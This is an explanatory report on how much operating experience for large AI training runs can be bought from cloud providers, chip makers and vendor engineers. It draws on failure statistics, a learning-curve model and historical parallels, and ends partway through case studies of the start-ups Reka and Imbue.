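# Buying operating experience for AI training from cloud providers and hardware vendors

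## What operating experience is and which parts of it are for sale

Operating experience is what an organisation learns from training runs, in which thousands of specialised chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) work together for weeks or months to adjust the numbers inside one large AI model. This experience is built into the organisation's people, tools and routines, and an organisation with more of it wastes less computer time. Cloud companies and chip makers sell some of theirs. A newcomer can rent machines that someone else maintains, use a supplier's software to restart failed jobs, or pay for engineers who have seen the same faults before.

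Operating experience is different from a recipe, which is the written instructions for training a model, including its architecture, data mix, settings, schedules and code. A recipe fits on a disk, so a company can publish it and a thief can copy it. Some operating experience is also on disk, in scripts and fault logs. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down, or cannot fully write down. How much operating experience money can buy matters to a start-up planning its first model and to anyone judging what a rival could do with a stolen recipe.

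### How a large run works and why it stops

A training run proceeds in steps. In each step, every chip takes its own share of a batch of text and calculates how to change the model's numbers so that it predicts that text better. The chips then combine their results over the network and all apply the same update. One recent run took 450,000 steps, each on about 34 million tokens (fragments of words), according to *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), an account of six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

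A cluster is a set of AI chips wired together so that they can work on one job. Each update to the model needs results from every chip, so they all wait for the slowest one, and if one fails the job stops. In this respect a cluster is more fragile than an ordinary data centre, where the other machines carry on. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) describes single component failures at Meta that could leave thousands of GPUs idle.

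The standard protection is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the run from which it can restart. The start-up Reflection saved a 7.7-terabyte checkpoint every 250 steps while training its Beam model on 6,144 GPUs (Reflection Team, *Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). After a fault, software or a person has to notice it, find the bad machine and replace it, ideally with a hot spare, a working machine kept idle for this purpose. Then all the chips reconnect, load the last checkpoint and repeat the steps completed since it was saved. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives times for these stages at Meta. Finding replacements without spares took up to five minutes. Reconnecting took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

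Larger jobs are interrupted more often. If a job uses N servers and each causes r interruptions a day, the mean time between failures (MTBF) is 24/(N·r) hours. Doubling the number of servers halves the MTBF, unless the servers also become more reliable.

The most familiar figures on interruptions come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which lists 466 in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta had planned 47 of them. The other 419 averaged one every three hours, and Meta attributed about 78% of the unplanned ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, because automation handled the rest.

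Meta's interruption rate has since fallen from about 3.8 per 1,000 servers a day for Llama 3, assuming eight GPUs to a server, to the 2.3 that Salpekar and colleagues count on a later job with about 32,000 GPUs. The newer job was twice the size and ran almost as long between faults, about 2.6 hours. Faulty GPU computation dropped from the most common cause of interruptions to the fourth after Meta worked on specific failure modes and isolated failing chips more aggressively. Operating experience contributed to this improvement, though changes in the hardware may explain part of it.

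Meta's experience with 32,000 GPUs did not carry over smoothly to 100,000. The larger job had a failure every 18 minutes and took up to 10 minutes to recover, which left 44% of the time for training. At the smaller job's failure rate per server, it would have had a failure about every 50 minutes, so it failed more often per server as well as in total. Meta then redesigned the training method so that the healthy parts of the cluster keep training while a failed part restarts, which raised the share of time spent training to 80%.

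Reflection's training run for its first open-weight release shows how a newcomer fares. It needed 103 recoveries in 20.2 days of effective running, or one every 4.7 hours, on a fifth as many chips as Meta's 32,000-GPU job. That is roughly three times Meta's rate per chip, though the comparison is loose because Reflection used a newer generation of hardware and the two companies may count differently. The run's goodput, the share of paid cluster time that advances training, was 77.0%. This slightly overstates its efficiency, because the chips took a median of 34 minutes after each restart to return to 90% of full speed, and goodput counts those slow minutes as productive.

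Crashes are easier to diagnose than hangs, calculation errors or slowdowns. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a fault produces a clear error message, engineers notice it in about a minute and locate it in 2 to 15 minutes. Diagnosing one job that hung took them more than an hour and a half, and finding a chip that occasionally miscalculated took over eight hours of stress tests. At Meta, 37 interruptions from calculation errors were traced to seven machines, and each investigation took hours to days. Other parts slow down without failing. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on network software for training, cites an average duration of 72 minutes for slowdowns caused by congestion, during which the slowest link limits the speed of the whole cluster.

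### Five layers of experience

Operating experience includes several kinds of knowledge, which can be divided into five layers. Suppliers sell some of these more readily than others.

The lowest is the building and its hardware: power, cooling, machines and cables. Power events knocked out Reflection's entire fleet several times. While training Llama 3, Meta found that the data centre's power draw can suddenly change by tens of megawatts when tens of thousands of GPUs pause or start together, and that midday heat changed training speed by 1–2%. Operators mostly learn such things by running a full building under heavy load.

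The next layer up is the network and cluster software, which covers storage, the scheduler that assigns jobs to machines, and the health checks that remove bad machines. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the cluster-software company Lablup, describes a storage bottleneck in a Korean run on 504 GPUs that appeared with 60 servers but had not shown up in tests with two to four. Three of the cluster's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a machine from a job, and knowing which three is valuable only on that cluster.

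The training framework is the software that splits the model across chips, overlaps calculation with communication and writes checkpoints. Much of it is free. Reflection built its framework from Megatron-LM, Nvidia's open-source framework, but still had to tune it at full scale to get the last part of the speed. One small routine was crowding out network traffic, and replacing it shortened every step by 10%. In the Korean run, speed fell by 22% as the team went from 16 servers to 60, and the team had to retune how it divided the model.

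The next part of operating experience is making decisions during a run. People keep changing a run after it starts. Over three months on ByteDance's platform, 17.3% of all recorded incidents were deliberate restarts to alter code or data. Meta adjusted Llama 3's data mix during training, adding mathematics, non-English text and more recent web pages. The K2 team swapped its data mix about halfway through.

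The hardest of these decisions concern loss spikes. The loss measures how badly the model predicts its training text, and it should fall gradually, but sometimes it jumps. Near step 199,555 of the K2 flagship's first phase, it went from about 0.9 to about 18. The team's software repeatedly resumed from a checkpoint just before the spike, and the spike kept recurring at nearly the same step. Rewinding about 3,500 steps finally got past it. Then new spikes appeared further on, and the software resumed from one checkpoint more than forty times before a deeper rewind worked. Over the whole pre-training run, the team rewound beyond the latest checkpoint 40 times. The team deliberately sets no limit on automatic retries, because a run stuck retrying is a sign that someone must choose how far to rewind.

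K2-Horizon comes with its data, code and training logs, which make an unusually complete recipe. Deciding how far to rewind training still takes judgement, probably of a tacit kind. Some runs need much less of this judgement than others. Meta saw few loss spikes in Llama 3 and never had to intervene to correct a diverging run.

The last layer is the organisation that coordinates the other four. Reflection gave every launch a named owner, froze the software before starting and rehearsed at a smaller scale. During the run, two people were always on call, in 24-hour shifts with a handover meeting, and they recorded every failure and its fix in a logbook that later shifts could search. These practices are simple and no secret, but a group that has never done a long run has to discover that it needs them.

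A team can learn quickly within a single run. For the final 20% of its steps, Reflection relaunched with its accumulated fixes, including better alert thresholds, a different checkpoint frequency and stricter hardware detection. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%, though the second figure covers only 3.4 days, so luck may have helped. Reflection also found that the frequency of interruptions depended more on the cluster than on its own training software, so it concentrated on reducing the training time lost to each one. This matters to a buyer because the supplier largely determines how often the job stops, while the buyer's own tools strongly affect how much time each stop wastes.

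### What suppliers sell

The sellers are hyperscalers (large general cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google), neoclouds (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips), and chip makers. Their offers range from machines with hardly any help to services in which the customer never deals with the machines.

With bare machines, the supplier runs the building and repairs hardware, and the customer does nearly everything else. Reflection had an arrangement close to this. Its providers fixed power faults and storage problems, while its own engineers wrote the scheduler, the checkpointing system, and the service that tests machines and retires bad ones.

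In a managed cluster, such as Nvidia's DGX Cloud, the supplier also runs the network and cluster software, monitors the machines, replaces bad ones and keeps the scheduler working. In an undated post on training reliability, Nvidia says that when the customer and operator are separate, model builders usually meet a problem first and then have to chase the infrastructure team for the data to explain it. Nvidia says it kept downtime from hardware failures below 1% for its own Nemotron models on fewer than 10,000 GPUs. It describes the calculation as hardware's share of total downtime, so the figure doesn't mean that goodput was 99%.

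With a managed training service, the provider runs the cluster and handles recovery from failures, and the customer supplies the training job. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells SageMaker HyperPod, which can replace a faulty part and copy the model's state from healthy chips without going back to a checkpoint. AWS claims in *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports checkpointless training* (2025) that this cuts recovery from hours to minutes. The hours figure is for a team that pauses the cluster and diagnoses the fault by hand. Reflection's in-house system resumed training in a median of 9.7 minutes, so a team with good tools of its own would gain much less than a beginner.

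HyperPod handles more of the training framework for some customers than for others. Customers who use its ready-made recipes for public models such as Llama can let a job grow and shrink with the available machines without changing any code, according to AWS's *Introducing elastic training on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* (2025). Those with their own architectures have to make some modifications. AWS has experience with the product's recovery technology, which it says it used to train its latest Nova models on tens of thousands of chips. In internal studies on clusters of 16 to just over 2,000 GPUs, AWS measured over 80% less downtime than with checkpoints.

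With a training API, the customer never deals with the cluster. The customer sends data and training commands, and the provider works out how to run them on many chips. Tinker, from Mira Murati's start-up Thinking Machines, has commands to compute an update, apply it, sample from the model and save its state. Thinking Machines says the customer writes the training loop and chooses the measure of error, while the company handles scheduling, resource allocation and failure recovery. *Fine-Tuning Simplified*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that other firms take a customer's data and return a tuned model without giving the customer any control over the loop.

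Tinker therefore covers three layers completely, but for a much smaller job. It fine-tunes existing models by training a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. Customers cannot use it to train a large model from scratch. Since July 2026, the models they can fine-tune have included the company's own open-weight model, Inkling (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026).

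Finally, a buyer can get vendor engineers to work alongside its own staff. They can in principle help with any layer, and nothing else on the list provides tacit knowledge directly. The Korean run came close to this arrangement. Lablup, the telecoms company SKT, the model developer Upstage, Nvidia's Korean branch and the storage vendor VAST Data shared one monitoring system, and Lablup thinks no single team could have found the storage bottleneck. Lablup has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the symptoms spanned several companies' products. The example also suggests a limit to this help, since storage engineers can advise on a loss spike only if they have also trained models.

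The table gives the usual division of work; real contracts blur it.

| What the buyer pays for | Building and hardware | Network and cluster software | Training framework | Decisions during a run | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare machines | Supplier | Mostly buyer | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer |
| Managed cluster | Supplier | Supplier | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer |
| Managed training service | Supplier | Supplier | Shared | Buyer | Buyer |
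| Training API | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier | Buyer, for fine-tuning only | Buyer, but little needed |
| Vendor engineers | Advice | Advice | Advice | Advice, if they have trained models | Some advice |

### A learning curve with bought experience

In many industries the cost of a unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative experience doubles. The usual formula for this learning curve is

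y = a·x^(−b)

where x is cumulative experience, a is the cost of the first unit, y is the cost at experience x, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. In AI training the unit could be a run, and the "cost" could equally be time lost or the number of failures. If each doubling saves 20%, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32.

Bought experience enters through x:

x = own experience + θ · supplier's experience

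Here θ is the transfer coefficient, the share of the supplier's experience that works for the buyer as if it were the buyer's own. It ranges from 0, where the buyer gets only rented machines, to 1, where the buyer benefits as much as if it had done the supplier's runs itself. Economists have measured this kind of transfer between firms in older industries, but nobody seems to have measured it for AI training.

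Suppose, with invented numbers, that an incumbent has done 20 runs. Its unit cost is 20^(−0.32), or 0.38 of what its first run cost. A newcomer with one run and no help has a unit cost of 1.00. If it hires a supplier that has done 50 runs, then at θ = 0.1 its effective experience is 1 + 5 = 6 runs and its cost is 0.56. At θ = 0.3 it has 16 effective runs and a cost of 0.41, and at θ = 0.38 it would match the incumbent. The supplier's record matters as much as θ does. If the supplier has done only 5 runs, the newcomer's cost at θ = 0.3 falls only to 0.74.

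The formula may be too encouraging for newcomers. It implies that even a poor transfer removes most of the gap, because a learning curve is steepest at the start. But it treats experience as a single quantity, and the five layers are a good reason to doubt that. Suppose half of the newcomer's cost comes from layers the supplier never touches, such as the choice of data and the response to loss spikes. That half stays at its first-run level, the other half falls to 0.41 of it, and the total falls only to about 0.70. A single θ also doesn't show whether the buyer has learned anything. A training API may work very well during the contract but leave the buyer with no added experience when it ends, whereas a year beside good engineers may add some permanently.

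The terms of the formula suggest three questions to ask about each case of bought help. The first is what the supplier provided, in which layers, and how many comparable runs it had done itself. The second is what the buyer already knew. People need prior knowledge to understand and use outside knowledge, and this absorptive capacity probably affects θ more than anything in the contract does. The third is what the buyer still had to learn by running its own jobs after buying all the help it could.

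## Chemical plants and office computing: two industries where newcomers bought experience

Companies were buying experience from suppliers long before anyone trained a large AI model. Oil companies hired specialised engineering firms to design and build their refineries, and many American firms paid an outside bureau to process their data before they learned to run a computer. Unlike most of the AI cases, these are old enough to show what became of the buyers. Economists have also measured how much one organisation's experience helps another, and their study of memory chips comes close to a direct estimate of the transfer coefficient, θ.

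### Contractors that built chemical plants

In the early twentieth century, oil and chemical companies mostly designed their own processes and hired outside firms for parts of the work, such as piping or wiring. *Domestic Markets and International Competitiveness* (Arora and Gambardella, 1996) describes how these firms took on harder jobs until some could design, engineer and build a whole plant. Bechtel started as a civil engineering contractor, Lurgi and Lummus made equipment, and Scientific Design grew out of new processes that its engineers had developed. The first clients were typically large oil companies. Chemical companies were slower to hire contractors, partly because of a tradition of secrecy and partly because many had large design departments of their own.

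The business began to grow quickly after the Second World War, when demand for chemicals in the advanced Western economies grew about three times as fast as national income. Freeman (1968), in *Chemical Process Plant*, described the contractors as a new group of firms and found that they had engineered nearly three-quarters of the major new plants of 1960–66. Arora and Gambardella's data cover 25,835 plants that companies built or planned between 1970 and 1990. The 169 specialised firms they identify held more than 75% of the engineering contracts where the engineer is known. Buyers are recorded as engineering about 5% of plants themselves, but the real share is probably higher, because a blank entry can mean that the buyer did the work and never reported it. Even when the blank entries are included in the total, the specialists' share is about 65%.

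Most contractors were not major innovators. The producer that developed a process typically also built the first large plant. Once a contractor had the details, it could build copies for other clients and improve the design with each one. *Implications for Energy Innovation from the chemical industry* (Arora and Gambardella, 2009) concludes that contractors were most effective at moving new processes down the learning curve, and that working for many clients gave them skills no single chemical company could match. A newcomer could therefore hire a supplier with more construction experience than the incumbents had.

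But the contractors sold design and construction, and the buyer ran the plant. The closest AI equivalent would be a supplier that builds a working cluster, tests it and leaves.

Evidence from developing countries suggests that specialised suppliers helped newcomers, rather than mainly saving established companies money. *Specialized technology suppliers, international spillovers and investment* (Arora, Fosfuri and Gambardella, 2001) looked at all investments in chemical plants in developing countries during the 1980s. It found that developing countries invested more in a process when more specialised suppliers of it were operating in rich countries. The working-paper version, *Division of Labor and the Transmission of Growth* (1997), estimates that one more supplier of a process would have raised expected investment by $100 million to $200 million, with larger effects for mature technologies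 and larger countries.

The reasoning is that the number of suppliers depends on the industry's size in rich countries, so demand in a developing country shouldn't affect it much. This helps, but it doesn't rule out a common cause, since a process that is simple to build, or whose product is in demand everywhere, might attract both contractors and investors. Even if an extra supplier does raise investment, it might do so by bringing experience that the others lack or just by forcing them all to charge less.

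This study doesn't give a value for θ, because it measures whether companies invested in plants, not how well the plants ran. An investor might go ahead with a contractor even at θ = 0.2 if the alternative was no contractor at all. But the result supports the idea that a market in experience can let companies enter an industry they would otherwise have stayed out of.

Small firms and firms in developing countries relied on contractors more than others did for licences, which provided the legal permission and technical information needed to use a process. In engineering and construction, however, the 100 largest plant owners did only slightly more of the work in-house than everyone else, although they could presumably have done much more. For them, hiring a contractor was an ordinary way to save money. By 1999, an Indian refinery and chemical complex costing about $6 billion, then the largest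 ever built on a new site, could open with the latest technology and attract little comment. Arora and Gambardella's explanation is that an Indian firm did not need to design its own refinery when it could buy the technology at a reasonable price.

### Computing as a service, then in-house

Attewell (1992), in *Technology Diffusion and Organizational Learning*, argued that the obstacle to adopting complicated technology is a lack of know-how. Most earlier accounts of how a technology spreads had focused on firms hearing about it from others. In the early years of business computing, a manager could easily learn what computers were good for, but running one was much harder. Attewell called this difficulty a knowledge barrier.

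The barrier created business for firms that could help customers get around it. A service bureau owned a computer and employed people who understood it, so customers could send in their records and get back the results. Consultants helped firms that wanted their own machines, and manufacturers made the machines simpler. As the barrier fell, computing spread faster, and firms that had bought it as a service took it in-house. Attewell supported this account with survey data and close observation of American businesses.

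Part of the argument applies well to large clusters. A specialist serving many customers often sees problems that any one customer rarely sees, so it learns to handle each one at a lower cost. For example, a chip that occasionally miscalculates may show up once in a newcomer's first long run and set it back by days, while a cloud operator with many customers has a test for it.

What the bureaus' customers learned is less clear. They moved their computing in-house as computers became easier to use, and might have done so even if the bureaus had taught them nothing. Machines also became much cheaper, which gave firms another reason to own one. The history therefore shows that a firm can postpone learning, sometimes until there is much less to learn, but not that a firm learns by being a customer.

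Hardware spread fairly quickly. *Did Computer Technology Diffuse Quickly?*, a working paper on mainframes from 1968 to 1983, finds that average equipment was never more than six or seven years behind the best. It finds little evidence that slow adoption of new hardware explains the long delay before computing improved its users' economic performance. This is compatible with Attewell's view that know-how was scarcer than hardware, although data on equipment alone can't confirm it.

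Experienced users had to learn again when the technology changed. Arora and Gambardella cite work by Bresnahan and Greenstein on American firms that moved from mainframes to client-server networks of smaller machines. Each firm had to adapt the new system to its own business, which Bresnahan and Greenstein call co-invention, and the time and money this took made firms resist and delay the switch. A supplier could sell the machines and the software, but much of the adaptation depended on how the customer worked.

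### What economists have measured about transfer

The nearest thing to an estimate of θ comes from Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, who used quarterly data on 32 makers of memory chips from 1974 to 1992. Experience matters a great deal in this industry. Early in a chip's life as much as 90% of output can be faulty, and practice can bring that below 10%. Irwin and Klenow define a firm's effective experience as

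E = own output + α · output of other firms in the same country + γ · output of firms in other countries

with all output cumulative. This is the formula for bought experience from the previous section, except that it has one θ for domestic firms (α) and another for foreign ones (γ). Each doubling of E cut costs by about 20%. Across the chip generations α averaged 0.28 and γ averaged 0.32, so a firm learned a little less than a third as much from another firm's chip as from one of its own. Knowledge crossed national borders about as easily as it moved within them.

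Even with a coefficient of 0.3, a firm could get more than half of its effective experience from others, because the rest of the world had usually made more than three times as many chips as any one firm. If a firm had made 1 million chips and everyone else had made 4 million, its effective experience would be 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2 million chips, with 1.2 million of that coming from others.

The figure is quite uncertain. Irwin and Klenow had no data on production costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares, using a model of how chip makers compete. If customers respond less to price than the model assumes, the averages for α and γ fall to 0.19 and 0.23. If customers respond more, they rise to 0.35 and 0.40. The main estimates also depend on a simplifying assumption about how experience lowers costs, and Irwin and Klenow say that if it is wrong, their spillover figures are too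 high. Dropping the assumption makes the estimates very imprecise. For one generation, α is 2.27 with a standard error of 3.17.

A later paper on the same industry, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, accounts for firms making several kinds of chip at once. It finds that learning effects are smaller overall and largest early in a product's life. This fits the earlier point that bought experience is worth most to a beginner.

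A θ of about 0.3 is a reasonable first guess for a buyer of AI training help, but the true value could be higher or lower. Irwin and Klenow couldn't identify how knowledge travelled between the firms they studied. Engineers may have changed jobs or swapped information, or firms may have shared it in joint ventures, although firms in joint ventures didn't appear to learn more from each other than unconnected firms did. A paid supplier has a reason to help that a competitor lacks, which suggests a higher θ. But the firms in the study all made the same kind of chip and already knew how to manufacture it, and a beginner would probably learn less.

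Whether experience transfers can depend more on ownership than on similarity of work. *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (Darr, Argote and Epple, 1995) followed 36 Pennsylvania pizza shops with ten franchise owners for a year and a half. The shops sold the same products under the same brand. A shop's costs fell as it gained experience and as other shops with the same owner did. Experience at shops with different owners had no detectable effect. For these shops, θ was therefore about zero between owners and above zero within one owner's shops.

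The result is discouraging for buyers because the shops learned nothing measurable from neighbours with other owners, even though they all had the same written instructions. But the owners weren't selling each other help. Shops with a common owner had reasons to talk regularly, and a good support contract might produce some of the same contact. Darr, Argote and Epple also found that shops quickly lost what they had learned, so a buyer who receives help only once may not keep the benefit for long.

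*Learning from Customers* (Clark, Huckman and Staats, 2013) studies a company whose doctors read medical scans for outside hospitals. Its data cover 2.7 million readings by 97 radiologists for 1,431 customers, enough to separate a doctor's total experience from experience with one particular hospital. Experience with a hospital improved a doctor's performance on that hospital's scans, beyond the effect of general experience. The company's collective experience with the hospital helped too. The study can't be used to estimate θ, because it measures how well the supplier performed and not what the hospital gained. It does suggest that part of a supplier's experience is specific to its existing customers. A cloud company that has run 50 large jobs for others would therefore bring a new customer less than 50 jobs' worth of experience, and would become more useful as it learned that customer's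 software and got to know its staff.

### The objection from absorptive capacity

Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) gives the main reason to doubt that newcomers can buy experience at all. It defines absorptive capacity as the ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. Firms build this capacity largely through their own research and production. In a fast-moving field, a firm that doesn't invest early may never catch up, because it can't tell which outside developments matter.

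Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm can hire experts or consultants, but that an important part of absorptive capacity is specific to the firm, such as knowing how its departments work together and who can solve which problem. An outsider doesn't bring that knowledge, and the firm can't buy it and put it to use quickly.

If they are right, θ rises with the buyer's own experience and is lowest for the buyers who need help most. In the previous section's invented example, a newcomer with one run hired a supplier with 50, and θ = 0.3 cut its cost to 0.41 of the first-run level. If inexperience reduced θ to 0.05, the newcomer would have only 3.5 effective runs and a cost of 0.67 of the first-run level, even with the same supplier and contract.

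Their evidence is indirect. They used a survey of research managers in American manufacturing to study how research spending varied with the kind of outside knowledge a firm needed. They did not follow firms that bought help without having done any research, so the two older industries are a useful test.

The evidence from chemical plants seems to count against the strong version of the objection, that buyers need deep knowledge of a process before a contractor can be any use to them. Inexperienced buyers entered the industry with contractors' help, and small firms and firms in developing countries relied on contractors most for licences. If the objection were right, the pattern should have been the reverse. The test is incomplete, because investment data don't show whether a beginner's plant ran as well as an experienced company's. Still, it is hard to believe that beginners would have kept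 buying plants they couldn't operate.

The service bureaus are a partial second counterexample. A firm could get its data processed while knowing almost nothing about computers, but prior knowledge mattered more once it wanted a computer of its own. *The Assimilation of Software Process Innovations* addresses a question Attewell left open about which firms adopt a difficult technology while the knowledge barrier is still high. It concludes that they tend to be firms for which learning is less expensive, because they already have related knowledge or have enough work to spread the cost over. This is close to what Cohen and Levinthal would predict.

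So the objection seems right about learning but too pessimistic about use. A supplier can substitute for the buyer's knowledge when it can deliver something finished, such as a plant that meets its specification or a completed payroll. It can do much less when the buyer has to combine the supplier's knowledge with its own decisions. In AI training, a supplier can replace a broken server by itself, but choosing how far to rewind after a loss spike also requires the buyer's judgment. A newcomer might therefore have a θ near 1 for hardware repair and near 0 for decisions during a run.

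### A standard process and a technology that changes every year

A chemical contractor could build copies of a plant because the process changed little. The oil-refining specialist UOP began in the 1930s with methods for breaking up and rearranging oil molecules, and was still working in the same areas about sixty years later. Experience from one client's plant was still useful for the next. This may be why Arora, Fosfuri and Gambardella found that extra suppliers had a larger effect in mature technologies.

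The American synthetic rubber programme of the Second World War shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of a standard process. The government had Dow Chemical build large plants for styrene, a key ingredient, and supervise the construction of several others. National output of styrene rose from under 2 million pounds a month in 1941 to 40 million by the end of 1944. The programme also required every participating company to use a common recipe for the rubber. Arora and Gambardella think that standardising early on a workable technology helped output rise so fast. But they also report the historian Peter Morris's view that the common recipe made it harder to test and introduce better ones, and several important improvements came from companies outside the programme.

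Memory chips are closer to AI training, with product cycles of three to five years. Irwin and Klenow tested whether experience with one generation of chip reduced the cost of the next, and found an economically important effect in only two of seven cases. So a supplier whose experience is one generation old may have little to offer, however many units it has made. Meta had a milder version of this problem when its failure rate per server rose as it moved from 32,000 GPUs to 100,000.

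Rapid change also hurts incumbents. When chip makers moved from the 16K generation to the 64K, seven firms entered the market without experience of the earlier chip and five others left. A newcomer to AI training may likewise do better to start with a new generation of hardware, when nobody has much practice, than to compete with experienced rivals on an old one. But its suppliers will also have little experience with the new hardware.

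Passing on new knowledge is hard even inside one company. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* looks at how chip makers moved new production methods from development into their factories. The companies did better when the two sites were close together and had duplicate equipment. New processes also slowed learning on existing ones by drawing scarce engineers away to fix early faults. For a buyer of AI training help, this is a reason to prefer a supplier that runs the same chips and network itself, and to ask whether the supplier's best engineers will still be available when the next generation of hardware arrives.

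Contractors also needed many customers. Arora and Gambardella stress that specialist suppliers do much better when a market grows by adding buyers than when existing buyers get bigger. Thousands of plants gave chemical contractors plenty of practice. Many companies now fine-tune models or train small ones, so suppliers can gain experience of that work in much the same way. Training runs on tens of thousands of chips are far rarer, and a company that does one has little reason to let its supplier use the lessons to help a competitor. Chemical producers, by contrast, often licensed their processes once the first plant was running, and contractors depended on that licensing.

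## Reka and Imbue: start-ups on rented clusters, 2023–24

Many of the companies renting out AI chips in 2023 had hardly any experience of running large training jobs, whereas chemical contractors had usually built several plants before a newcomer hired them. Nvidia's H100 chip was new and scarce, so start-ups took whatever machines they could get. Two of them, Reka and Imbue, published frank accounts of what went wrong. Providers still vary a lot in 2026, but some now offer as standard what Reka and Imbue had to build for themselves.

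### Reka's leased clusters

Reka trains models that handle text, images, video and audio. Its founders came from Google Brain and DeepMind, then Google's two main AI research groups. In March 2024, one of them, Yi Tay, described the company's first year in *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness*. Reka leased several clusters, each with hundreds to thousands of chips. *Reka Core, Flash, and Edge* (Ormazabal, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that, at its peak, the company had about 2,500 H100s and 2,500 of the older A100s, in as many as six clusters from a mixture of vendors.

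Tay left Google in spring 2023, but more than 90% of Reka's computing power did not arrive until mid-December. For much of the wait, the company had about 500 A100s and was already committed to the delayed order. In Latent Space's interview *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*, Tay said that a provider who owed 1,000 chips would typically deliver 500 and then add a few machines at a time. New machines were often the least reliable, so each delivery could bring new failures.

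Reka found it almost impossible to tell in advance what a rented cluster would be like. The better ones were passable, with annoyances that took engineers a little time to fix. The worst failed every few hours because of bad cabling or faulty GPUs, and Tay calls them totally unusable. Clusters from the same provider could differ just as widely. Some clusters had stable machines but storage so slow that saving a checkpoint timed out, and some providers accidentally deleted Reka's checkpoints.

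Reka's technical report gives estimated failure rates for four unnamed providers. The early phase is the first few weeks after a provider hands over a cluster.

| Provider | Chips in use | Machine failures a week, early phase | Machine failures a week, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | More than 20 | 3 |
| B | 300 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 100 | More than 30 | 3 |
| C | 300 | Not given | 3 |
| D | 300 | Not given | 2 |

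With 300 chips in use, Provider C's machines failed 15 times as often as Provider B's. Provider A's cluster, once it settled down, had about 1.5 failures a week per 1,000 chips, compared with about 3.4 unplanned interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run. The comparison is loose because Meta's count includes software faults, but it suggests that a start-up could rent a cluster about as reliable as one run by a leading AI company, though it couldn't count on getting one.

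Ormazabal and colleagues mainly attribute the difference between the early and later phases to whether earlier customers had used the cluster for training across many machines. A large training job exposes bad machines, which the provider then repairs. The next customer benefits from this experience through the repaired hardware, without needing any absorptive capacity. The benefit is lost whenever the provider adds new machines, which some customer must be the first to use.

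Support was as uneven as the hardware. Some providers were polite, some sent canned responses, and some blamed Reka for everything that went wrong. Reka and the providers also disagreed about refunds. If one machine breaks and stops a 500-chip job for four hours, the customer loses 2,000 chip-hours. Tay said providers thought in terms of refunding only the broken machine, which is 32 chip-hours if it has eight chips. Under those terms, a provider bears less than 2% of the loss, so it has a weak incentive to prevent failures or keep hot spares. Most of the providers Reka tried couldn't swap in a spare automatically.

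Reka had to build much of the missing infrastructure itself. It wrote monitoring tools and faster checkpointing, and installed its own storage system based on the open-source software Ceph. The new storage made reading and writing data much faster but gave the team another system to maintain. Tay recalled that on slow storage, a checkpoint of a 20-billion-parameter model could take around 30 minutes. Reka chose how often to save based on how stable a job was, and accepted a 1–2% loss of training speed. It also needed ways to move data and jobs between clusters, since no single provider could supply enough chips in one place. People took turns watching the runs, including at night.

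### What experience at Google did and did not replace

Tay had spent more than three years at Google and helped lead the work on PaLM 2, one of its large language models. He once accidentally left a 20-billion-parameter model training there for a month, and the run never failed. He thinks it would have failed within days on rented GPUs. Tay suspects that the team looking after Google's self-designed chips mattered more than the chips themselves.

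At Google, Tay had in effect been the customer of an excellent managed service. When he left, he knew a great deal about training models but little about keeping machines running, because colleagues had always done that for him. His case supports the worry that a buyer of a fully managed service may have gained little operating experience by the time the contract ends.

Some of Tay's software knowledge didn't carry over either. The Google code he preferred had little support outside the company and was unfamiliar to colleagues who had never worked there. Reka chose PyTorch, a widely used open-source framework, and Tay spent his first months struggling with ordinary tools such as Git and Docker. He also had to write a converter to change how one program split a model across chips, because the program didn't do this automatically as he had assumed.

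Experience from Google was most useful for choosing how to train. A large lab can test its choices on progressively larger models, but Reka didn't have enough chips. It ran a few short experiments and then changed many things at once, relying on intuition that Tay and others had built up in earlier jobs. Only three to five people worked on pre-training, and some were new graduates. The runs had very few loss spikes, even though the team used high learning rates, which make each update to the model larger and training less stable.

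So the founders already had the experience that is hardest to buy, and struggled with the layers that providers were supposed to supply. A newcomer without people that experienced could have rented the same clusters and done much worse. Reka has continued to train its own models. Its *Rho-1* (2026) introduces a 19-billion-parameter model trained from scratch.

### How Imbue brought up its cluster

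Imbue, a start-up building AI agents, got involved in the hardware much earlier. Dell's *Imbue to Develop Next-Generation AI Models* (2023) announced a $150 million agreement for a system of nearly 10,000 H100s, managed by Voltage Park, a new cloud company. At launch, Voltage Park offered large customers only bare machines. Imbue's chief technology officer, Josh Albrecht, said in Latent Space's *State of the Art* that Imbue helped Voltage Park decide what to order and how to design the networks.

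Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model* (2024) covers one cluster of 4,088 H100s in 511 machines, with over 12,000 connections. Dell made the machines, Nvidia supplied the chips and H5 ran the data centre.

Imbue installed the operating system on one machine by hand and used that machine to set up the others. About 10% of the machines failed to boot. Imbue wrote checks to find the causes, which included unplugged cables, broken power supplies and GPUs that the machines didn't detect. Dell retested some of the machines and data-centre staff repaired others, while Imbue started using the healthy ones.

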